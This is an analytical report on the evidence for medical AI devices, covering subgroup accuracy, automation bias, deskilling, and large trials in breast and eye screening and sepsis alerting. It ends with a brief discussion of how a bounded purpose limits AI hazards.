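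The largest group, 565 of the 948 devices, had an intended use that did not mention age. If the head-scan program's label listed only "emergency patients", a doctor would find no warning there against using the program on a four-year-old.

Even tools designed for children often lack separate results for different groups of patients. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* found only one tool, SenseToKnow, that explicitly reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. This gap matters particularly for autism, which doctors already tend to miss in girls.

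### Products that held up

The best evidence that commercial systems can treat groups equally comes from the English diabetic eye screening programme. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems that had European device certification or were awaiting it. The test used stored images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. White patients made 32% of the visits, Black patients 17% and South Asian patients 39%. The companies had not trained their systems on these images and could not see the human grades.

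For the more severe stages of retinopathy, every system found at least 95% of cases, and sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the systems showed no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation, and their data support this well for the most dangerous disease.

The picture is less even for all disease that needs a referral, most of which is milder:

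| System | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| EyeArt | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| OphtAI | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| DRISTi | 91% | 84% | 86% |
| Retmarker | 88% | 80% | 83% |
| Remidio | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| MONA | 83% | 84% | 85% |

DRISTi and Retmarker were about seven percentage points less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients, but they also raised fewer false alarms among Black patients. Among patients who needed no referral, DRISTi flagged 38% of Black patients and 54% of White patients. The White patients were older, and older eyes trigger more false alarms, but a rough calculation suggests that age explains only about three percentage points of that difference. The same cut-off seems to have been stricter in effect for Black patients. If so, the problem may be easier to fix than if the software could not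 detect the disease in darker eyes.

NEC's nearly equal results are less impressive than they look, because it flagged about 70% of people who needed no referral, and a system that flags most people is unlikely to show a large gap in sensitivity between groups. EyeArt did almost as well while flagging 40% of people who needed no referral.

Age made a bigger difference than ethnicity in some systems. MONA found 90% of referable disease in people under 30 but 76% in those aged 75 or over.

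The milder cases that the systems missed were seldom urgent. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between five and 24 visits that had led to an urgent referral. A seven-point gap here therefore probably caused less harm than it would in a search for brain bleeds.

As in the veterans study, companies could decline to take part, and only eight of the 25 invited took part fully. The supplementary appendix lists reasons for withdrawal, including a lack of confidence that the system would perform well on these images.

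Another authorised device performed less evenly across groups. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran an FDA-authorised program on the mammograms of 4,855 women without breast cancer. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Because none of the women had breast cancer, the study does not show whether the program missed more cancers in some groups than in others.

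### Do clinicians have the same gaps?

A program that works better for some groups than others may still be an improvement if the doctors it helps have gaps just as large. In eye screening, the human graders who look at the images first did about equally well for every ethnic group. They correctly referred 96% of White patients and 97% of Black and South Asian patients with active proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form of the disease. But like some of the programs, they did worse with older patients, finding 99% of these cases in people under 30 and 92% in those aged 75 or over.

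These figures somewhat overstate the graders' accuracy. A more senior grader rechecks only a tenth of the images that the first grader calls clear, so many of the first grader's misses become the official answer.

Dermatologists do diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors and asked for up to four possible diagnoses. Without AI, the dermatologists included the right one 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, which for the primary care doctors is about a fifth of their overall accuracy.

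Daneshjou and colleagues likewise found that dermatologists did worse on the photographs of dark skin in their set. For chest X-rays, it is much harder to tell whether radiologists or the models are more even-handed, because the models' labels come from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a model trained on their reports can learn to do the same, and a test against those reports won't reveal it. Daneshjou and colleagues avoided this problem by using biopsies to confirm the diagnoses, but few X-rays have an equally reliable check.

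## What happens when clinicians rely on it?

Most authorised AI devices advise a clinician, and one defence of selling them on modest evidence is that the clinician will catch their mistakes. But clinicians will catch fewer mistakes if they check less carefully when the device raises no alarm. The imaginary head-scan program misses 10% of bleeds. If a radiologist reads every scan as carefully as before and also misses 10%, independently of the program, together they will miss only 1%. If the radiologist relaxes when there is no alarm and overlooks half of the bleeds the program missed, together they will miss 5%.

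Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. People may act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both mistakes in aviation and other monitoring work, where the automated systems did not use AI.

### Following wrong advice

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

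| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate the harm a real product would do. They compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from right advice improving the radiologists' ratings. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would also be poor, and radiologists who used it every day might soon stop trusting it.

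*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison without AI. The researchers gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were as causes. Each participant was assigned two cases to judge without AI and six with a research model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

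A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and changed as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased advice therefore lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. On these figures, if a model without explanations behaved like the biased one for more than about a fifth of patients, clinicians would be less accurate with it than working alone.

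The explanations should have exposed the bias, because some heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is related to a patient's age but is not a sign of pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better with the biased models. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance, though a moderate benefit is still possible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when explanations were added, which was not a significant further gain.

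These results are relevant to the FDA's rule exempting some decision-support software from review if doctors can examine the basis for each recommendation. Heatmaps are a crude kind of explanation, and software that analyses images doesn't qualify for the exemption. A plain list of the test results behind a recommendation may work better. But it seems unsafe to assume that doctors who can check the reasoning will notice when it is bad.

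People may also defer to advice from any source. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A program is still riskier than a bad colleague in one respect, because it can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

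### Have later studies found the same?

Newer experiments have had more mixed results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers called 23% of these scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. This supports Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects readers, and suggests that it may protect them fully on some tasks, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

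*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found automation bias "in its purest form" only about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors larger. The pathologists resisted bad advice partly because they formed their own view first and were reluctant to change it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The strongest contrary result comes from breast screening, where two readers normally assess each mammogram in turn. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader was more likely to overturn it if it came from the AI than from a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than human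 readers at the chosen cut-off, and the second readers corrected many of its mistakes but not enough to make up the difference.

Automation bias is therefore real, but its size varies widely with the task, the readers' experience and the order in which they see the evidence. All of these experiments took place outside ordinary care, and readers may be more or less careful when a patient's health depends on the answer.

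### Ignoring right advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning. The usual cause is alarm fatigue, in which staff learn from frequent false alarms that alarms seldom matter. This response is often reasonable. If only one sepsis alert in 20 or 30 is correct, a nurse who assumes the next one is false will nearly always be right.

Alarm fatigue means a more sensitive program can help fewer patients. Suppose the head-scan program flags 45 of 50 bleeds, with 95 false alarms, and radiologists respond promptly to 80% of its alarms. They quickly reach 36 patients with bleeds. The hospital then lowers the cut-off, and the program flags 47 bleeds but the false alarms double to 190. If radiologists now respond promptly to only 60% of alarms, they quickly reach about 28 patients with bleeds. A test of the program alone would still show sensitivity improving from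 90% to 94%.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the same ones repeat. They also cite a 2026 colonoscopy study in which doctors became less responsive to the AI's prompts over a sequence of procedures. Screening alerts before they reach doctors can help, but somebody else has to do it.

Like false alarms, an obvious mistake by a program may lead doctors to distrust it and dismiss its good advice. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes this reaction, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It makes automation bias harder to correct, since warning users about the program's mistakes could lead some to go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

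### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who has relied on AI for months may also do worse when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an authorised Olympus device that marks possible growths on the video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the device was on.

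The researchers looked at roughly three months before the device arrived and three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations with it in place. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

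The main result is the fall of six percentage points in examinations without AI (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Reliance on the device is a plausible cause, because a separate experiment had found that endoscopists move their eyes less when AI marks growths for them.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and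 thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The detailed results raise further doubts. About two-thirds of the fall came from five of the 19 endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the device arrived. One explanation is that something other than AI lowered detection throughout the second period, and the device made up for about half the loss.

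Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argued for a more favourable reading, in which doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to work the device can't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

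A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of GI Genius, a commercial device of the same type. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

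| Endoscopists | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the device than before they had it. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using the device.

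A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline either, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The device's developers were on the study team. Lasting loss of skill has not been established on present evidence, but it is a reasonable and common worry. In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

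### Who keeps a program to its purpose?

The maker states a device's intended uses on the label, but users decide whether to keep to them. In the United States, doctors may generally use an authorised device for purposes its label doesn't list. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do this with AI. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, such as the people who used a heart-rhythm monitor during heart attacks, and from the link between usage problems and recalls.

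In the Norwegian trial, doctors used the device differently even under supervision. The researchers advised them to switch it on while withdrawing the camera, but two of the 13 doctors left it on for the whole examination. About 13% of the patients had inflammatory bowel disease, which can make abnormal tissue look different from the examples in the device's training data. Neither use necessarily broke the terms of the device's authorisation, but a test on typical patients would not show how well the device worked in these conditions.

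Users can also use a program beyond its intended purpose without deciding to. Suppose the head-scan program's label allows it only to sort the queue. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of unflagged scans turn out normal may start to read unflagged scans faster. The radiologist is then partly relying on the program to rule out bleeds, which it isn't authorised to do. Similarly, a radiologist who signs whatever a program suggests is letting it make decisions when it was only meant to advise.

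Doctors may also have a personal reason to agree with the program. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that agreeing may seem less risky than overruling the AI and having to defend that decision if it turns out to be wrong.

Software can enforce some limits on its use. It could reject a child's scan if the file gives the patient's age, as Google's eye-screening system in Thailand rejected poor photographs. But it can't easily detect whether a radiologist has looked properly at a scan before agreeing with the software's result.

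### Measures that researchers have tested

A program could limit the damage from wrong advice by withholding its uncertain predictions. A 2023 experiment that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite found that suppressing some recommendations reduced automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of a model's predictions with clinicians who saw only the more certain ones. Hiding the uncertain predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. For the head-scan program, this could be a bad trade, because a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm.

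Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the program's might help, judging by the pathologists who stuck to their first view. But it takes more time, and the same pathologists also rejected good advice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest techniques that prompt doctors to think for themselves, and cite an experiment in which telling people that a detection aid can make mistakes helped them find cancers.

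To preserve doctors' skills, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. The audits would reveal a loss of skill, but the practice may not be enough to prevent it. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell.

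## Where has medical AI held up in large trials and routine use?

Most experiments on how doctors use AI take place outside ordinary care, but breast screening is the main exception. Researchers in Sweden and Germany have studied more than half a million women in working screening programmes, and their results are the best evidence so far that a narrow system can be safe in use.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

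In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The program was Transpara, an authorised device in both Europe and the United States. In the AI group, screening worked as follows:

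1. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but had instructions to look at the program's marks on suspicious spots only after reading the images themselves.
4. The radiologists decided whom to call back. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

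The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear result | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
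| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, abnormal cells that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never make a woman ill, so finding them can lead to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. But about half of the 23 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and the number of low-grade ones did not increase.

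### Why the missed cancers matter most

The number of cancers found cannot show that a program is safe, because it leaves out the cancers that screening missed. Some of those cause symptoms within a year or two. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear result and the next screening an interval cancer. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive.

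Interval cancers were a particular concern in MASAI because about 92% of the women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. If Transpara had given low scores to fast-growing cancers and high scores to many slow-growing ones, radiologists could have found more cancers overall and still put more women in danger.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers over two years, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is a stronger claim than the data support. It is safer to conclude that screening with little more than half the readings was not much worse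 at preventing interval cancers, and may have been better. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Many would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat, while some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these cases, because finding cancers earlier should leave fewer to find in the same women next time.

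No program that reads mammograms could prevent every interval cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the first readers had plainly missed 17% of the cancers and that another 41% had not been visible.

A newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, addressed this limit by adding a better scan, MRI. Software called AISmartDensity, apparently a research tool and not an authorised device, selected 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but a high predicted risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that over 27 months, interval, larger or spreading cancers appeared in 4.8 per 1,000 of the women who had an MRI scan and 26.1 per 1,000 of those who did not. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly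 three women against 17. The trial compared MRI with no MRI, so it establishes that the selected women benefited from the scan, but not that the AI selects women better than the older method, which uses breast density.

MASAI's results may not apply to every screening programme. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and a software upgrade to such machines disrupted another breast-screening AI program in Scotland. The Swedish sites did not record race or ethnicity. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for AI to eliminate.

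The results also come from only one version of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on stored mammograms in Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the MASAI version. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that upgrades may therefore find more cancers but still miss as many of the dangerous interval cancers.

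Some groups of women in MASAI were too small to support firm conclusions. Among the 2,173 who had already had breast cancer, radiologists found ten cancers with AI and eight without. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, in women with earlier breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy, an authorised program correctly located only 3 of 18 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed all 18, so these were hard cases, but the program would have been little help in catching what they missed.

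In November 2026, England launched a larger £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Routine screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study covered more ordinary conditions than MASAI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The program, Vara MG, an authorised device in Europe, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the program considered it highly suspicious, the program showed a "safety net" alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

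Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women with and without AI. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the program had tagged as normal.

But the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their old software for the others, because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. As a result, the comparison group had a disproportionate share of the cancers.

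Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis. Before correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment. The adjustment seems to have been good, because it found almost no effect when the researchers tested it on a fake intervention that should have had none. It accounted for the tag and for which radiologists read the images, but a radiologist may also have chosen the viewer for reasons that nobody recorded.

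PRAIM also had no results on interval cancers when it was published, and overdiagnosis is a bigger worry than in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Some of the team worked for the company that makes Vara. PRAIM alone would be promising but not conclusive. It is useful mainly because its results are in the same direction as those of a randomised trial, across many more radiologists and types of machine.

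### Eye screening without a doctor

In both breast studies, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Some programs for diabetic retinopathy are autonomous, meaning they give a result without a doctor looking at the image. If one of these programs wrongly clears a patient, no specialist is there to notice.

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports its trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care offices. Office staff took the retinal photographs for the program after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and a separate scan of the retina, and a specialist centre graded these without relying on the program's photographs.

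IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of about 87%, and its specificity was about 91%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, so the trial showed a drop of about ten points before the product went on sale. Testing before sale is meant to catch such drops, though the trial team included people from the company that made the program.

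Evidence from routine use came much later. Google's retinopathy program, which has European authorisation, has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, researchers drew a random sample of images and had three American ophthalmologists grade each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,537 patients sampled this way at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023.

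Among photographs clear enough to grade, the program's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It rated the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still meant a referral, so all 146 patients with severe disease were due to see a specialist. With only 146 cases, the true share of patients with severe disease who are not referred could still be as high as 2.5%. When the researchers included swelling at the centre of the retina, which also threatens sight, the program failed to refer 3.7% of patients.

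These figures probably make the program look somewhat better than it is. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, left out images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably the difficult ones. The graders also saw the same photographs as the program, so neither could find disease outside the frame. The program could not grade 21% of patients' images, about the same share as Google's system rejected in its early Thai clinics. This problem affected a third of patients over 60. The program refers patients whose images it cannot grade, which is safe but sends many healthy people to a specialist.

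Even so, most of the field lacks a study like this one, which checked an authorised program against experts over four and a half years of ordinary use. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first such large-scale study of any authorised AI device in ophthalmology, seven years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Google has since licensed the program to partners for about six million more screenings, according to its *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI*.

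Detecting the disease saves sight only if the patient then gets treatment. Two randomised trials described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* suggest that an immediate result makes this more likely. In the ACCESS trial, every young person offered an autonomous AI test during a diabetes appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who got an AI-supported result at once attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader.

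One product's success is weak evidence that its competitors work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several programs in India, and their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98%, an even wider spread than among US veterans.

### A sepsis alarm with results on deaths

Hospital warning systems have a weaker record than screening programs, and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is probably the best of them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Bayesian Health sells it. It was not an authorised device during the main study, which was published in 2022.

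TREWS ran at five hospitals for two years. It raised 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. In the Michigan study of Epic's first model, only 12% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis. One reason for the difference may be that TREWS waited for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert, as clinicians had requested. Waiting reduces false alarms but also shortens the warning time.

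Patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a difference of 3.3 percentage points, and the company reports a relative difference of 18%. Together, these figures imply about 15 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

However, the study compared patients who all had an alert, grouped by how promptly clinicians responded, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. A doctor may confirm sepsis quickly in a patient with textbook signs and slowly in one with several confusing illnesses, who is more likely to die anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences in the records, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The study is therefore good evidence that prompt responses are associated with better survival, but much weaker evidence that installing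 TREWS saves lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the system's better record partly to its design, on which nurses and intensive care doctors advised from the start, but accepts that there is no single cause.

Since then TREWS has spread without a randomised trial that settles the question. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a wider rollout across its hospitals, and has invested in the company. The FDA cleared TREWS in April 2026. Few competitors have better evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* includes 11 studies of sepsis alerts, only three of which measured patient outcomes or treatment. One of these was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

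### When an accurate program changes little

Colonoscopy and breast screening have the strongest evidence of benefit from AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. But in one large colonoscopy trial, the program did its task well and made no difference to the main result. In that trial, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues randomly assigned 3,213 people with a positive stool test in the Spanish bowel screening programme to a colonoscopy with or without a commercial device that marks possible growths.

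With the device, doctors found advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, in 34.8% of people, compared with 34.6% without it. The device helped them find more growths of 5 mm or less, but these seldom become dangerous. The doctors were already very good without it, finding at least one adenoma in 62% of people. Similarly, in the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but experienced doctors did not. A program can prevent only the harm that people would otherwise fail to prevent, and its sensitivity doesn't measure how much harm that is.

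### What the successes have in common

The programs with the best records do a stable task. A cancer on a mammogram looks much the same from year to year, whereas doctors have redefined sepsis and treat it differently from one hospital to the next. The successes also share some features of the programmes around them:

| | Input | How missed cases come to light | If the program fails or is unsure |
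|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Standard views from one maker's machines | Cancer registry | Two radiologists read the mammogram |
| PRAIM | Standard views from five makers' machines | Follow-up over two to three years | Radiologists read it without a tag or alert |
| Google in India | Photographs from three types of camera | Experts regrade a random sample | The patient sees a specialist |
| TREWS | Whatever staff enter in the records | Later diagnoses in the records | Staff diagnose sepsis as they did before |

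The fallback to people mattered in MASAI. Transpara failed to analyse 342 mammograms because of software faults, so those women got the standard double reading. Radiologists also called back only 39% of the women with the highest scores. Calling back all of them would have added about 400 callbacks, most of them probably false alarms, to the 1,110 in the AI group.

Some programs with these features have still failed. The retinopathy programs that missed up to half of cases among US veterans had the same stable task and similar photographs. A large trial only tests whether a program works, and a company with a good product has more reason to agree to one. Standard images and a human fallback probably do make a program safer, and follow-up reveals its failures.

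Most of this infrastructure existed before the AI. Sweden already had a cancer registry, regular invitations and two readers for every mammogram, so the MASAI team could add a program and count the cancers it missed. An emergency department that bought the imaginary head-scan program would have fairly standard scans and a radiologist as backup, but probably no register of missed bleeds. The department would have to build one before it could produce evidence like Sweden's.

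Nobody seems to have counted how many authorised devices have comparable evidence. The nearest figure comes from Windecker and colleagues, who found 12 randomised trials among 903 devices, or 1.3%. Even if the true number were five times as high, more than 90% of the devices would have no randomised trial.

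## Does a bounded purpose make safety easier to establish?

The screening programs that held up in large trials all had a stable task, and a bounded purpose helps to provide one. It also removes or reduces several hazards that worry writers on advanced AI. Other hazards remain, because they come from the patients, the equipment, and the people who build and use the program:

| Hazard | Effect of a bounded purpose | Example |
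|---|---|---|
| Open-ended action | Removes it | The head-scan program can flag a scan and do nothing else |
| Goals the system chooses for itself | Removes it | The program scores each scan and makes no plans |
| An unlimited range of inputs | Reduces it | It receives only head scans, though from any patient and scanner |
| Unfamiliar patients or equipment | Leaves it | A mammography program flagged about three times as many women after a machine upgrade |
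| The wrong target | Leaves it | An algorithm for choosing the sickest patients predicted cost instead |
| Misuse | Leaves it | People having heart attacks relied on a heart-rhythm monitor |
| Errors that nobody notices | Leaves it | Epic's first sepsis model often warned doctors after they had already acted |

Most known failures of medical AI fall under the last four rows of the table or come from ordinary software bugs. A bounded purpose therefore protects well against loss of control, but much less against the ways these products have failed patients.

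### Limiting what a system can affect

Mateusz (2025), in *Bounded AI might be viable*, tried to work out how limits could make even very capable systems safe. Mateusz, who did the work at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes AI whose large effects stay inside one chosen domain and obey further limits within it. For effects inside and outside the domain, a developer would have to say how large they could get and whether people could interrupt them. For the head-scan program, the answers might be:

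| | How large can the effects get? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (reading head scans) | A patient may die after a missed bleed, and the same fault may affect every hospital that uses the program | Only if somebody notices the fault |
| Outside the domain | Very small | Yes, by switching the program off |

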